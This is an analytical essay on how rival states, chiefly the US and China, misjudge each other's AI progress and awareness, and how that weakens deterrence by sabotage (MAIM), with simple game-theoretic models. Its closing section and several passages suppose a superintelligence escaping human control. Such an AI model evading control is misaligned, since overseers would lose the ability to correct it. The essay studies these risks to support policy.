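# Information asymmetry between rival states about AI progress and its effect on deterrence

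## Deterrence by sabotage and what it requires rivals to know

Information asymmetry between rival states means that one government knows something relevant that another does not. In the competition over artificial intelligence (AI), a government may not know how capable its rival's systems are or what the rival's leaders think such systems could do for them. Strategists care about both because of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to one influential argument, a government with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other, its rivals would sabotage its projects rather than allow this, and the prospect of sabotage will deter every government from seeking such control.

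Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind, and the two governments' public statements can be read in more than one way. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" President Xi Jinping had warned in June of a "loss of control" of the technology, while his government rejected calls to slow its development. An analyst in Beijing could read Trump's sentence as evidence that Washington wants a monopoly on superintelligence, or as a slogan about jobs and exports. An analyst in Washington would have similar difficulty interpreting Xi's warning.

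### The basic concepts

Deterrence means discouraging an action by making it less attractive. *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives the example of the United States trying to deter China from invading Taiwan with the prospect of military intervention and severe economic consequences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, published the essay in a series whose authors speak for themselves. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail, as when a government arms an ally. Deterrence by punishment, such as economic sanctions, makes the action not worth taking even if it succeeds.

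A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, for example, to keep Iraq from ever getting a nuclear weapon. A pre-emptive attack aims to forestall an assault that the attacker thinks is imminent. Writers on AI use both words for the same acts of sabotage, because a rival's superintelligence would be a future danger that might arrive with little warning.

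A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Wildeford and Delaney describe it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* as a position in which even nuclear-armed adversaries could not put up significant resistance. The usual example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs.

Private information is what one side knows and the other cannot directly check. For example, a government has private information about its own resolve if it has secretly decided never to attack a foreign data centre, whatever its generals say in public.

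Something is common knowledge if both sides know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. If American and Chinese spies each discover that the other country's government fears superintelligence, both governments know that they share this fear, but it isn't common knowledge, because neither knows that the other has found out. A joint statement at a summit would make it common knowledge.

A government has strategic awareness, in the sense used here, when it understands that superintelligence could decide the balance of power and is ready to act on that understanding. A ministry that spends heavily on AI for factories and hospitals but never considers what a rival's superintelligence would mean for national survival lacks strategic awareness.

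### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The argument for deterrence by sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

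In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of deterrence by sabotage, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than others could answer them. It might even find a way to undermine nuclear deterrence. Most military gaps are damaging but bearable, but Hendrycks and Khoja think this one would leave the weaker side at the stronger side's mercy.

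Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a lead of a few months could become a huge lead in capability if AI systems designed their own successors at machine speed. They call this an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development rather than today's AI-assisted research. Their argument answers the objection that no one will get far enough ahead, given that Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States when they wrote. The size of the capability gap matters far more to a rival than the date on which anyone crosses a threshold.

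The argument is that a superintelligence threatens the state that is behind whether or not the leader can control it. If the leader keeps control, every other state depends on the leader's goodwill for survival. If the leader loses control, the system endangers everyone, including the leader's allies. A rival government can therefore feel threatened without first deciding whether humans can control such systems. Promises of good behaviour can do little to reassure it. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would take no solace from American assurances that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes.

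Rival states can act against an AI project that frightens them because advanced AI depends on very large facilities that are hard to hide, fragile supply chains for specialised hardware, and companies whose security Hendrycks and Khoja consider remarkably lax. The proposal arranges the possible responses on an escalation ladder, which rises from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities to wider hostilities that threaten things unconnected with AI. Escalating slowly gives the other side a chance to back down, as MIRI notes, and lets a government find out whether a mild measure is enough before it tries a harsher one. Most of these responses deter by denial, the threat that the project will fail, and only those at the top of the ladder add the threat of punishment.

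According to this argument, a government that expects all this will not openly bid for monopoly, because it expects to lose the project and perhaps much else. If every capable state reasons this way, the result is a deterrence equilibrium, a stable situation in which no state makes the bid because each expects the harm from the response to outweigh the benefit of the bid.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call MAIM the default regime because they think governments will drift into mutual threats as the technology advances, with or without a treaty. They argue that the motive and means for sabotage already exist. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that this default is not safe on its own. They describe it as "unstructured preemption", and they want agreed red lines (thresholds that would trigger a response), regular talks and eventually inspections to make it more stable.

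The proposal thus contains a forecast and a recommendation. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, calls them descriptive and normative MAIM. One can accept the recommendation while doubting the forecast, which, unlike the recommendation, depends on what governments actually believe.

### An assumption about minds

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider it enough for deterrence that states "collectively recognize their strategic situation". They also want each state's readiness to sabotage a threatening project to be common knowledge. Much of their argument depends on these two conditions, but leaders may not recognize their situation even when their data centres are exposed to attack.

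Suppose the United States leads in AI and China is behind. China's leaders must understand that an American superintelligence would endanger them, or they have no reason to threaten sabotage. They must also know roughly how far the American projects have progressed, or they cannot tell when to act. Even then, the American government will hold back only if it believes that China's leaders know both things, that China could do serious damage, and that China would accept the consequences.

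Second-order beliefs, or beliefs about what the other side believes, also matter to the challenger. If Chinese leaders think Washington does not take their readiness seriously, they will expect it to press on, and waiting for the threat to work will look like a mistake. Common knowledge prevents this reasoning, which can arise even when both governments are well informed.

Rivals understood nuclear deterrence unusually well. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, including a clear red line, visible attacks and the ability to retaliate after a first strike. The last is a strong mutual understanding of the other six, so a would-be attacker knew that devastation would follow and why. They judge that MAIM lacks this feature, at least for now, because it "is not (yet) widely understood".

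MIRI reaches a similar conclusion from general deterrence theory. Its essay lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and for each one it helps to ask who has to judge what correctly.

| Condition in MIRI's checklist | Who must judge what |
|---|---|
| The unwanted action requires crossing the red line | Whoever draws the line must understand the technology |
| The deterrer can monitor the red line | The deterrer must see the rival's progress |
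| The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly | The rival must grasp what would trigger a response |
| The deterrer's capability is credible | The rival must believe that the threatened measures would work |
| The deterrer's will is credible | The rival must believe that the deterrer would bear the cost of acting |
| The threat outweighs the possible gains | The rival must compare what it expects to lose with what it expects to win |
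| The rival responds to costs and benefits | The deterrer must read the rival's way of deciding correctly |

Under MAIM each state plays both parts, so each has to meet every condition twice. Hardware alone satisfies none of them.

In other accounts of the rivalry, states' behavior also depends on what they believe. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. This expectation can start a race even if it is false. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.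 They may be right, but a government chooses based on the payoffs it perceives, which may differ from the actual ones.

The proposal assumes that governments will recognise their situation, and its proponents are confident that they will. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the proposal to general readers, predicts that Xi or Vladimir Putin "would not stand idly by" as an American monopoly approached. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence services routinely spy on rival technology, and military cyber units prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. They add that many analysts in the American national security establishment already know the argument about superintelligence, and that one should assume Chinese analysts are "just as alert".

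This is a sound rule for cautious planning, because an American government that wrongly counted on Chinese ignorance might blunder into a war. It is less well supported as a description of China. The routine work of spies and cyber units explains why a government would have information and options, but not whether its leaders would use those options against projects in a nuclear-armed state. Strategic awareness includes that readiness, and analysts can be alert to a threat for years without persuading ministers to act.

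Delaney's review gives a rough sense of how much hangs on the point. He splits the forecast into three premises, with the United States as leader. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (he gives this about 70%). If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%). If both hold, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (about 60%). Multiplied together, these give roughly 25%:

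0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

If the premise about Chinese expectations were certain, the product would rise to 36%. The percentages are one researcher's personal judgments, and the premises depend on each other more than the multiplication suggests. Delaney says, for example, that China is less likely to act if it expects fierce American retaliation. The form of the premises is more informative than the numbers. The first is about what China will *expect*, and Delaney bases his 70% on a guess that Chinese awareness will grow as AI's effects become visible.

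### Four things a government may misjudge

A government can be well informed about one aspect of its rival and badly wrong about another. At least four aspects matter here, though people who discuss these problems often treat "uncertainty about the rival" as one quantity.

A state that relies on sabotage to deter a rival may misjudge how far the rival's AI has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats this as the main weakness of deterrence by sabotage. Even a spy inside the rival's laboratory would have difficulty predicting what its next model can do, because the developers themselves do.

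A rival may also fail to grasp the strategic importance of AI progress. Wildeford and Delaney think it possible, though unclear, that the United States could gain a decisive strategic advantage because China doesn't understand what is happening and so fails to react. They add that the United States could be just as slow to respond to Chinese advances. This could happen even to a government with excellent intelligence. Delaney observes that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than tracking its development, so a country could follow every American training run and still miss what it meant. He also reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than those in the United States that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China might be working on other designs when an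 American system overtakes it. A government can also make the opposite error and mistake an industrial policy for a bid for domination.

A state must also judge what its rival would do with a lead. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which the leader would almost certainly win a confrontation, from an overwhelming one, with which it would win at negligible cost. A leader with only a decisive advantage might prefer trade and rapid economic growth to a costly effort to crush its rival, particularly if some of the rival's nuclear weapons would survive. China cannot count on that, because any American promise made beforehand would have to hold after the United States had become immune to international pressure. Delaney considers a built-in rule forbidding American AI systems to help overthrow foreign governments or build successor systems without the same rule, but he doubts that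 Washington would accept so strong a constraint. Even the leader may not know its own intentions, since a president can be sincere about restraint and have no idea what a later president would do with the same power.

Last, a government may misjudge whether its rival can and will resort to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Washington might conclude that China would never take such a risk and treat its threats as a bluff. Delaney adds that China has a history of "final warnings" that came to little. Both sides may also be guessing about each other's capability. The MIRI essay describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either. The essay acknowledges that the sample is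 small, and a game reflects its designers' assumptions, but there is no real case to compare it with.

A state can misjudge a rival's AI progress, intentions or ability to sabotage, and these errors need different remedies. Inspectors in a data centre could reduce uncertainty about progress, but they would learn nothing about how the host country's leaders rank superintelligence among their worries, and little about what those leaders would do in a crisis. A visible test of sabotage might prove that a state can carry it out, but also make its intentions look worse.

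### When to act, and how the other side would know

The best-known early criticism of MAIM came from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They argued that a government would find it very hard to tell when a rival's AI had reached the critical point, and so when to act. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and misperception would become likely. The three feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

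Mazarr's later paper, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, takes the point further. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so there may be no critical moment for anyone to recognise. He grants that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that leaders who believed in a sudden leap might act on that belief. But he sees little sign that either the American or the Chinese government yet thinks in these terms. He instead proposes mutual promises not to attack AI projects, better intelligence, and a society that can absorb shocks. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want to make the American AI industry more resilient. Such measures would not eliminate misjudgment, but they would make it less damaging.

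Hendrycks and Khoja agree with critics that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or miscalculated escalation. But they reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and that critics have mistaken them for defects of MAIM. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a policy, since abandoning it would not give states a better view of each other's progress. It is a weaker defense of the forecast that states will drift into MAIM by default. If governments in a race tend to misread each other, they will still do so under that regime, even if it is called deterrence.

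Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the red line, and thinks a recursion would take months and be visible from outside. MIRI replies that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. The distance from permitted work, such as autonomous programming, to a decisive advantage might be very short, and the leader could cover it in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Moving the line earlier creates a different problem, because AI abilities tend to advance together. A model that a company builds to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not the company wanted that. A foreign government would have to infer a project's purpose from progress that looks the same either way.

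The essay also finds the plan for transparency circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on espionage alone. Yet a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The only way out MIRI sees is to threaten assets that have no clear link to dangerous AI, which would amount to blackmail and bring the parties closer to war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a gentler approach, in which deterrence begins with each side's own spying and sabotage capabilities and develops into verification as both sides tire of the danger. That would solve the problem if espionage alone gives each side enough information at the start.

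Hendrycks and Khoja are most persuasive when they argue that deterrence does not require precise lines. They define deterrence as shaping others' perception of risk, and exact thresholds are only one way to do that. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja say governments can clarify vague warnings through continuing talks. If talks fail, governments can use early, low-level sabotage to show the other side that it has crossed a line.

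That last claim is in some tension with another of theirs, that MAIM works even when the victim cannot identify the saboteur. Anonymous sabotage can make a project less likely to succeed, but it is a poor way to send a message. If engineers blame a failed training run on faulty equipment, they will repair the equipment, and their government will learn nothing about anyone's red line.

The power grid example also depends on rivals knowing that a limit exists, which they may not know in the case of AI. Every government knows that electricity is vital to the United States and that Americans would respond violently to losing it, so a vague warning leaves them unsure only about where the limit lies. With superintelligence, a government may doubt that its rival has a limit at all. It would then dismiss a deliberately vague warning as routine diplomacy and interpret silence as permission.

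## How doubt about the rival's understanding changes the decision to push ahead

A government that leads in AI must decide whether to seek a monopoly on superintelligence without knowing whether its rival would recognise the attempt and fight it. Modelling this decision as a simple game shows how confident the leader must be in its rival's understanding before the threat of sabotage restrains the leader.

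### The leader's calculation

Suppose the leader can push ahead with a bid or hold back. If the bid succeeds, the leader gains V. If the challenger attacks the project, the bid fails and the leader loses C, which covers the wasted investment, the damage and any fighting that follows. Holding back yields 0.

The leader believes with probability p that the challenger has strategic awareness. An aware challenger detects the bid in time and attacks with probability d. An unaware challenger does nothing. The leader therefore puts the chance of an attack at p × d, and the expected value of pushing ahead is

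(1 − p × d) × V − p × d × C

The leader holds back only if this is negative, which happens when

p × d > V / (V + C)

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader gains V = 100 if its bid goes unattacked and loses C = 60 if the rival attacks. The leader then pushes ahead unless it thinks an attack is more than 62.5% likely (100/160). If an aware rival would attack with probability d = 0.8, the leader is deterred only when p, its probability that the rival is aware, exceeds about 0.78. A leader that is 70% sure, which most people would call fairly confident, still expects to gain about 10 from the bid.

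If d is below 0.625, the leader is not deterred even when it is certain that its rival is aware. The rival would too often fail to see the project in time, fail to reach it or decide not to strike, so the leader would still put the chance of attack below the threshold.

A heavier penalty can compensate for doubt. If C rises to 300, the threshold falls to 0.25, and a leader facing the same d of 0.8 holds back once p exceeds 0.31. A bigger prize has the opposite effect. When V is more than four times C, a d of 0.8 cannot deter the leader at any value of p. This is a problem for deterrence by sabotage, because the belief that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance makes a challenger willing to attack, but it also leads a leader who shares it to put V very high and so makes that leader harder to deter.

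At the other extreme, if a failed bid left the leader no worse off than not trying, the threshold would be 1 and the leader would always try. Most steps on MAIM's escalation ladder work by denial, and in this game denial deters the leader only to the extent that failure harms it.

The size of the prize is disputed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not give any state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. If he is right, a bid would gain much less than its enthusiasts suppose. With V at 30, the leader would hold back once p exceeded 0.42, but only if its own officials agreed with Fearon, since the leader acts on the V it perceives.

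### Four combinations of belief and fact

The challenger's actual awareness is not part of the leader's calculation and affects only what happens afterwards. In the table, the leader "believes" that the challenger is aware if the leader's p is above the 0.78 threshold.

| | Leader believes the challenger is aware | Leader believes the challenger is unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger is aware | Leader holds back, and deterrence works as intended | Leader pushes ahead, and the challenger probably attacks |
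| Challenger is unaware | Leader holds back, though nobody would have stopped it | Leader pushes ahead and succeeds, unless the challenger becomes aware in time |

A leader that overestimates how much its rival understands holds back unnecessarily, and the result looks exactly like successful deterrence. This restraint is fragile, because one accurate intelligence report about the rival's ignorance could end it. If the leader correctly believes that its rival is unaware, it can gain the monopoly almost unopposed. Wildeford and Delaney think this is possible for the United States.

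The dangerous case is a challenger that recognizes the threat while its rival believes it does not. Imagine that China's leaders regard a new American computing complex as a threat to national survival, but officials in Washington think there is only a 30% chance that they see it that way. A Chinese diplomat warns that the project endangers his country's security. Chinese officials have complained for years about American restrictions on chip exports, so the Americans treat the warning as another trade complaint and offer to relax a few of the restrictions. China's leaders meant the warning to be about survival, so the offer looks to them like an attempt to stall.

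Using the earlier numbers, Washington estimates a 24% chance of attack and expects to gain about 62 from pushing ahead. The actual chance is 80%, which makes the expected value a loss of 28. Washington has calculated correctly from a false belief about Beijing. Both governments would have preferred American restraint to the resulting outcome, and Washington would have chosen restraint had it known what Beijing thought.

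The mistake could also make the aftermath worse. Officials who never understood that they had received a warning will see the attack as unprovoked, and they may retaliate more fiercely than a government that had knowingly taken the risk. The losses from the bid could then be well above the C in the original calculation.

### The effect of time

Ignorance may not last, and a challenger that is unaware today may become aware before the leader's project is finished. Suppose that the challenger is certainly unaware at the start and has a 30% chance of becoming aware in each year that it remains so. The chance that it is still unaware after n years is 0.7 multiplied by itself n times. With d at 0.8, as before, the leader faces these odds:

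| Length of the project | Chance that the challenger becomes aware | Chance of attack | Expected value of the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.30 | 0.24 | +62 |
| 2 years | 0.51 | 0.41 | +35 |
| 3 years | 0.66 | 0.53 | +16 |
| 4 years | 0.76 | 0.61 | +3 |
| 5 years | 0.83 | 0.67 | −6 |

A four-year project is barely worth the risk, and a five-year project is not. The leader therefore has a reason to hurry even if nobody is racing against it. Cutting a five-year project to three years turns an expected loss of 6 into an expected gain of 16, and reducing safety testing is an obvious way to save time. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. Here the leader feels pressure because it wants to finish while its rival is still ignorant.

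The leader also gains from concealment, in two ways. It can hide the project, which lowers d. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the chance of attack on a five-year project drops to 0.58 and the bid becomes worthwhile. Or it can leave the project visible but hide its significance, for example by having officials talk about productivity and medicine when discussing AI. If this lowers the challenger's yearly chance of becoming aware from 30% to 20%, even a six-year project is worth the risk.

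Speeding up a project can make it harder to conceal. A crash programme draws in scientists, electricity and public money, and foreign governments will ask why. If a three-year programme raised the yearly chance of awareness to 50%, the leader would face a 70% chance of attack, higher than the 67% it faced with the slower project.

Sarah Kreps, in her essay in the collection, makes a different argument for speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, so getting through it faster could reduce miscalculation. But she assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results and the scale of training. A leading state that exploits its rival's ignorance wants to move fast without revealing its progress, so her argument gives little support to that strategy.

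The leading state can also reconsider partway through a project. If a five-year project has run for four years and the challenger still seems unaware of it, only one year of risk remains, and finishing looks far more attractive than starting did. Companies may begin such a project for commercial reasons, without any government deciding to seek a monopoly. By the time officials weigh the strategic risk, most of the dangerous period may have passed.

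### What each side thinks the other believes

An aware challenger will try to estimate the leader's p to judge whether its threat is working. If Chinese leaders think Washington sees a 50% chance that they are aware, they can repeat the calculation and conclude that Washington expects only a 40% chance of attack and will push ahead. They must then either convince Washington that they understand the danger or prepare to strike. If they think Washington's estimate is 90%, they can expect restraint and wait.

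This second-order belief can be wrong even if everything else is right. Suppose the United States puts the chance of Chinese awareness at 90% and is holding back, but Beijing thinks the American estimate is 50%. Chinese analysts would then expect a bid, and they may mistake the next ordinary improvement in American AI for the start of one. China could then attack the United States even though the Chinese threat had already deterred it from making a bid.

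The challenger must also judge whether a project is a commercial venture or a bid for monopoly. Companies build most of the leading American systems and sell access to them, so a Chinese official could understand superintelligence and still see only companies competing for customers. Kreps argues that commercial leadership could weaken signalling between states, because companies' timelines and incentives can differ from their governments'. The value of 0.8 for d was based on the assumption that an aware challenger always recognises a bid for monopoly. If there is only a 70% chance that it does, d falls to 0.56 and the leader pushes ahead even if it is certain that its rival is aware. A government that wanted a monopoly would therefore have reason to leave the work to companies and present it as commercial.

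The reverse error is just as possible. The leading state may have only commercial aims, and perhaps no strategic awareness, while its rival believes the commerce is a cover for strategic aims. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also contributors to the collection, observe that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, so the leader has little evidence to offer that its aims are commercial. Officials who have never thought of their companies' products as a bid for world power will also see no reason to reassure anyone about them.

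### Why the rivals cannot simply tell each other

Governments often cannot prevent most of these errors by talking to each other. Fearon (1995) explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War harms both sides, so two rational governments should both prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons they may fail to reach one. One is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and incentives to misrepresent it. The other is that they cannot always commit to keeping a bargain that both would like.

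Fearon illustrated the problem of private information with a model in which one state presents its rival with a fait accompli, which the rival must either accept or fight. If the first state knows exactly what the rival will tolerate, it takes that much and there is no war. If it does not know how costly the rival finds fighting, taking more brings a larger gain if the rival accepts but makes war more likely. As long as the first state's own costs of war are not too high, its best choice carries some chance of war. The leader deciding whether to bid for superintelligence has fewer options, because it cannot reduce the risk by seizing a smaller share of a monopoly and must either accept the whole risk or not bid.

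Fearon then let the rival announce beforehand what it would fight over. If the rival loses nothing by making an announcement, the outcome stays the same. Every rival, whether or not it would really fight, wants to announce whatever produces the smallest grab, so the first state learns nothing from the announcement.

He found this pattern in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but the Germans had discounted it in advance because they knew Russia would have reason to exaggerate. Similarly, an American official would know that China has commercial reasons to sound alarmed about American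 AI.

German concealment made matters worse. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he hid how strongly it backed Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down. A state leading in AI runs the same risk if it hides the purpose of its project. It cannot ask its rival how it would respond to a bid for superintelligence without revealing that it is considering one, and the rival won't warn against a bid it doesn't know about.

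The challenger may have its own reasons to stay silent. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed explanation would have spoiled the plan of attack. A challenger that has hidden malicious code in its rival's data centres faces the same difficulty. Revealing the code would persuade the leader that d is high, but the leader's engineers would then remove the code and d would fall.

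Strategic awareness does not fit Fearon's theory perfectly. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who held that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate of an uncertain event. Fearon therefore treats disagreements that arise because the world is complicated as bounded rationality, a limit on people's ability to reason. If a challenger's analysts read every published AI result but miss its military meaning, their mistake is of this kind and falls outside his strictly rational account. The account does cover the leading state's uncertainty about whether they have made that mistake, because the challenger's leaders know what they think and the leading state does not.

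Talk may also be more informative here than in Fearon's model. A government that has never considered superintelligence will not think of threatening war over it, so a specific warning is some evidence of understanding. The warning is much weaker evidence of readiness to act, because a government that understands the danger but would never attack a nuclear power still has a strong incentive to threaten to.

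According to Fearon, a government can make its resolve believable by doing something a less resolute government would not be willing to do, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation on a threat. These actions are often convincing because they create a real risk of war, so a challenger that tries to correct its rival's low estimate of p may cause the conflict it was trying to prevent.

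Fearon's other cause of war, the commitment problem, would remain even if the rivals had better information. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of his explanations to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious, since a decisive strategic advantage would free the leader from its earlier promises. The challenger may therefore want to attack even if it understands the leader's intentions perfectly and finds them harmless. The post adds that greater transparency would probably reduce the chance of war, but could raise it if a country were alarmed by what it learned about its rival's AI. The simple game leaves out this risk, because in it a leader that discovers its rival is aware can only become more careful.

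### Models that assume both sides understand

Writers who have modelled the race to advanced AI mostly assume away the doubt about a rival's understanding that is central to this game. Katzke and Futerman (2024) do so deliberately in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept two premises of the argument that the United States should race to superintelligence before China gets there: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are broadly rational, put their survival first and are well informed about what superintelligence would mean. They argue that these premises make a race self-defeating, because an informed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it.

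Katzke and Futerman allow that the United States could race without a serious risk of war if its nuclear-armed rivals had not "woken up" to superintelligence, if it misled them about its progress, or if China thought itself likely enough to win that it would not risk an attack. They reject the first condition because the argument for racing assumes that China is racing too, which it would not be if it had not woken up. They consider successful deception unlikely because a rival could learn so much from energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. If China were confident of winning, the race would be dangerously close, with no time to spare for safety.

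This argument works against a leader that wants only to avoid falling behind, but not against one that wants the monopoly for its own sake. Such a leader would see a rival that does not yet understand the stakes as the best possible opportunity. Even a purely defensive government might reason that China will understand them in a few years and that finishing first is the only sure protection. Katzke and Futerman were criticising an argument on its own terms, so these objections limit where their reasoning applies more than they expose a flaw in it.

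They call the resulting situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But this result depends on both governments agreeing that racing alone is worth only 2. If one of them thinks it is worth 12, that government will race whatever it expects its rival to do.

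*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reduces the race to a similar choice. Two countries are developing AGI, which the report defines as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. The country that gets there first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents catastrophic risks such as loss of control over the system.

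If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does and both end up worse off than if neither had. If c exceeds the gain, they are in a coordination game, in which both stay cautious as long as each expects the other to.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks, and they list incomplete information and differing perceptions among the extensions left for future work. Their formula can still be used to work out what would happen if perceptions differed. Take A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, again for illustration, so that accelerating against a cautious rival gains 12. A government that puts c at 8 will accelerate whatever its rival does. A government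 that puts c at 20 would prefer mutual caution, but it will also accelerate if it expects its rival to, because the shared risk is then unavoidable and falling behind only adds to its losses. Both therefore accelerate if the more worried government judges its rival correctly. If it mistakenly thinks that its rival shares its fears, it stays cautious and falls behind.

The model also leaves out sabotage. Abraham and colleagues count instability between great powers as part of c, so the danger of conflict is the same whatever the rival understands. In the simple game, that danger depends on p, and a leader that thinks its rival is unaware can largely ignore the danger. They conclude that cooperation needs mechanisms based on common knowledge of the global risks. This is reasonable advice, but their model assumes both countries already see the risks identically, so a government cannot use it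 to work out how to reach that point.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not undergone peer review, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. Each of two states either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. Their choices depend on how far ahead the leader is, how much winning matters, how uncertain the technology is and how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be. The authors find four possible outcomes:

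- Both states pause because catastrophe looks too costly.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more.
- Both would pause if each trusted the other to do so.
- The leader pauses and the challenger races to overtake it.

The formulas show how worried about catastrophe a state must be to pause. When the two states are level, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low, a mutual pause is stable if each state thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Under the same conditions, a state will pause while its rival races only if it puts this ratio at about 8.9 or more. If the ratio is between these figures, each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

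Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as objective and the same for both sides, and they too leave differing beliefs to later work. Yet they acknowledge that governments act on perceptions, and argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because the perceived cost is rising. Much of their evidence comes from American opinion polls, open letters by researchers, and the actions of the American and British governments, which show little about opinion in Beijing. If one government put the ratio at 5 and the other at 1, both would still race, because the worried government would not pause alone. They also expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium stable in more cases, which is hard to reconcile with Kreps's view that uncertainty is the main source of danger.

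### What the simple game leaves out

In the game, the leader loses nothing by holding back, but in reality an aware challenger may then build superintelligence first. If the leader would lose 100 in that case and an aware challenger has a 20% chance of succeeding, the leader holds back only if p exceeds 0.93, compared with 0.78 before. If the challenger's chance is 30%, no value of p deters the leader. The rival's awareness therefore makes an attack more likely, which favours restraint, but also makes the rival a more serious competitor, which favours pushing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would answer that the leader can sabotage the challenger's project in turn, and their argument depends on this being true.

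In the game, an attack always stops the project, but in the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, sabotage slowed projects without ending them. If an attack succeeded only half the time, the leader would hold back only if it thought an attack was at least about 91% likely. If d were also 0.8, it would never hold back.

The game also leaves out the chance that the leader wins and then loses control of what it has built. Suppose that a completed superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, which would give the leader a payoff of -500. The expected value of completing the project then falls from 100 to 40, and the leader holds back once p exceeds 0.5. The risk of losing control can therefore restrain a government even if it has little fear of its rival.

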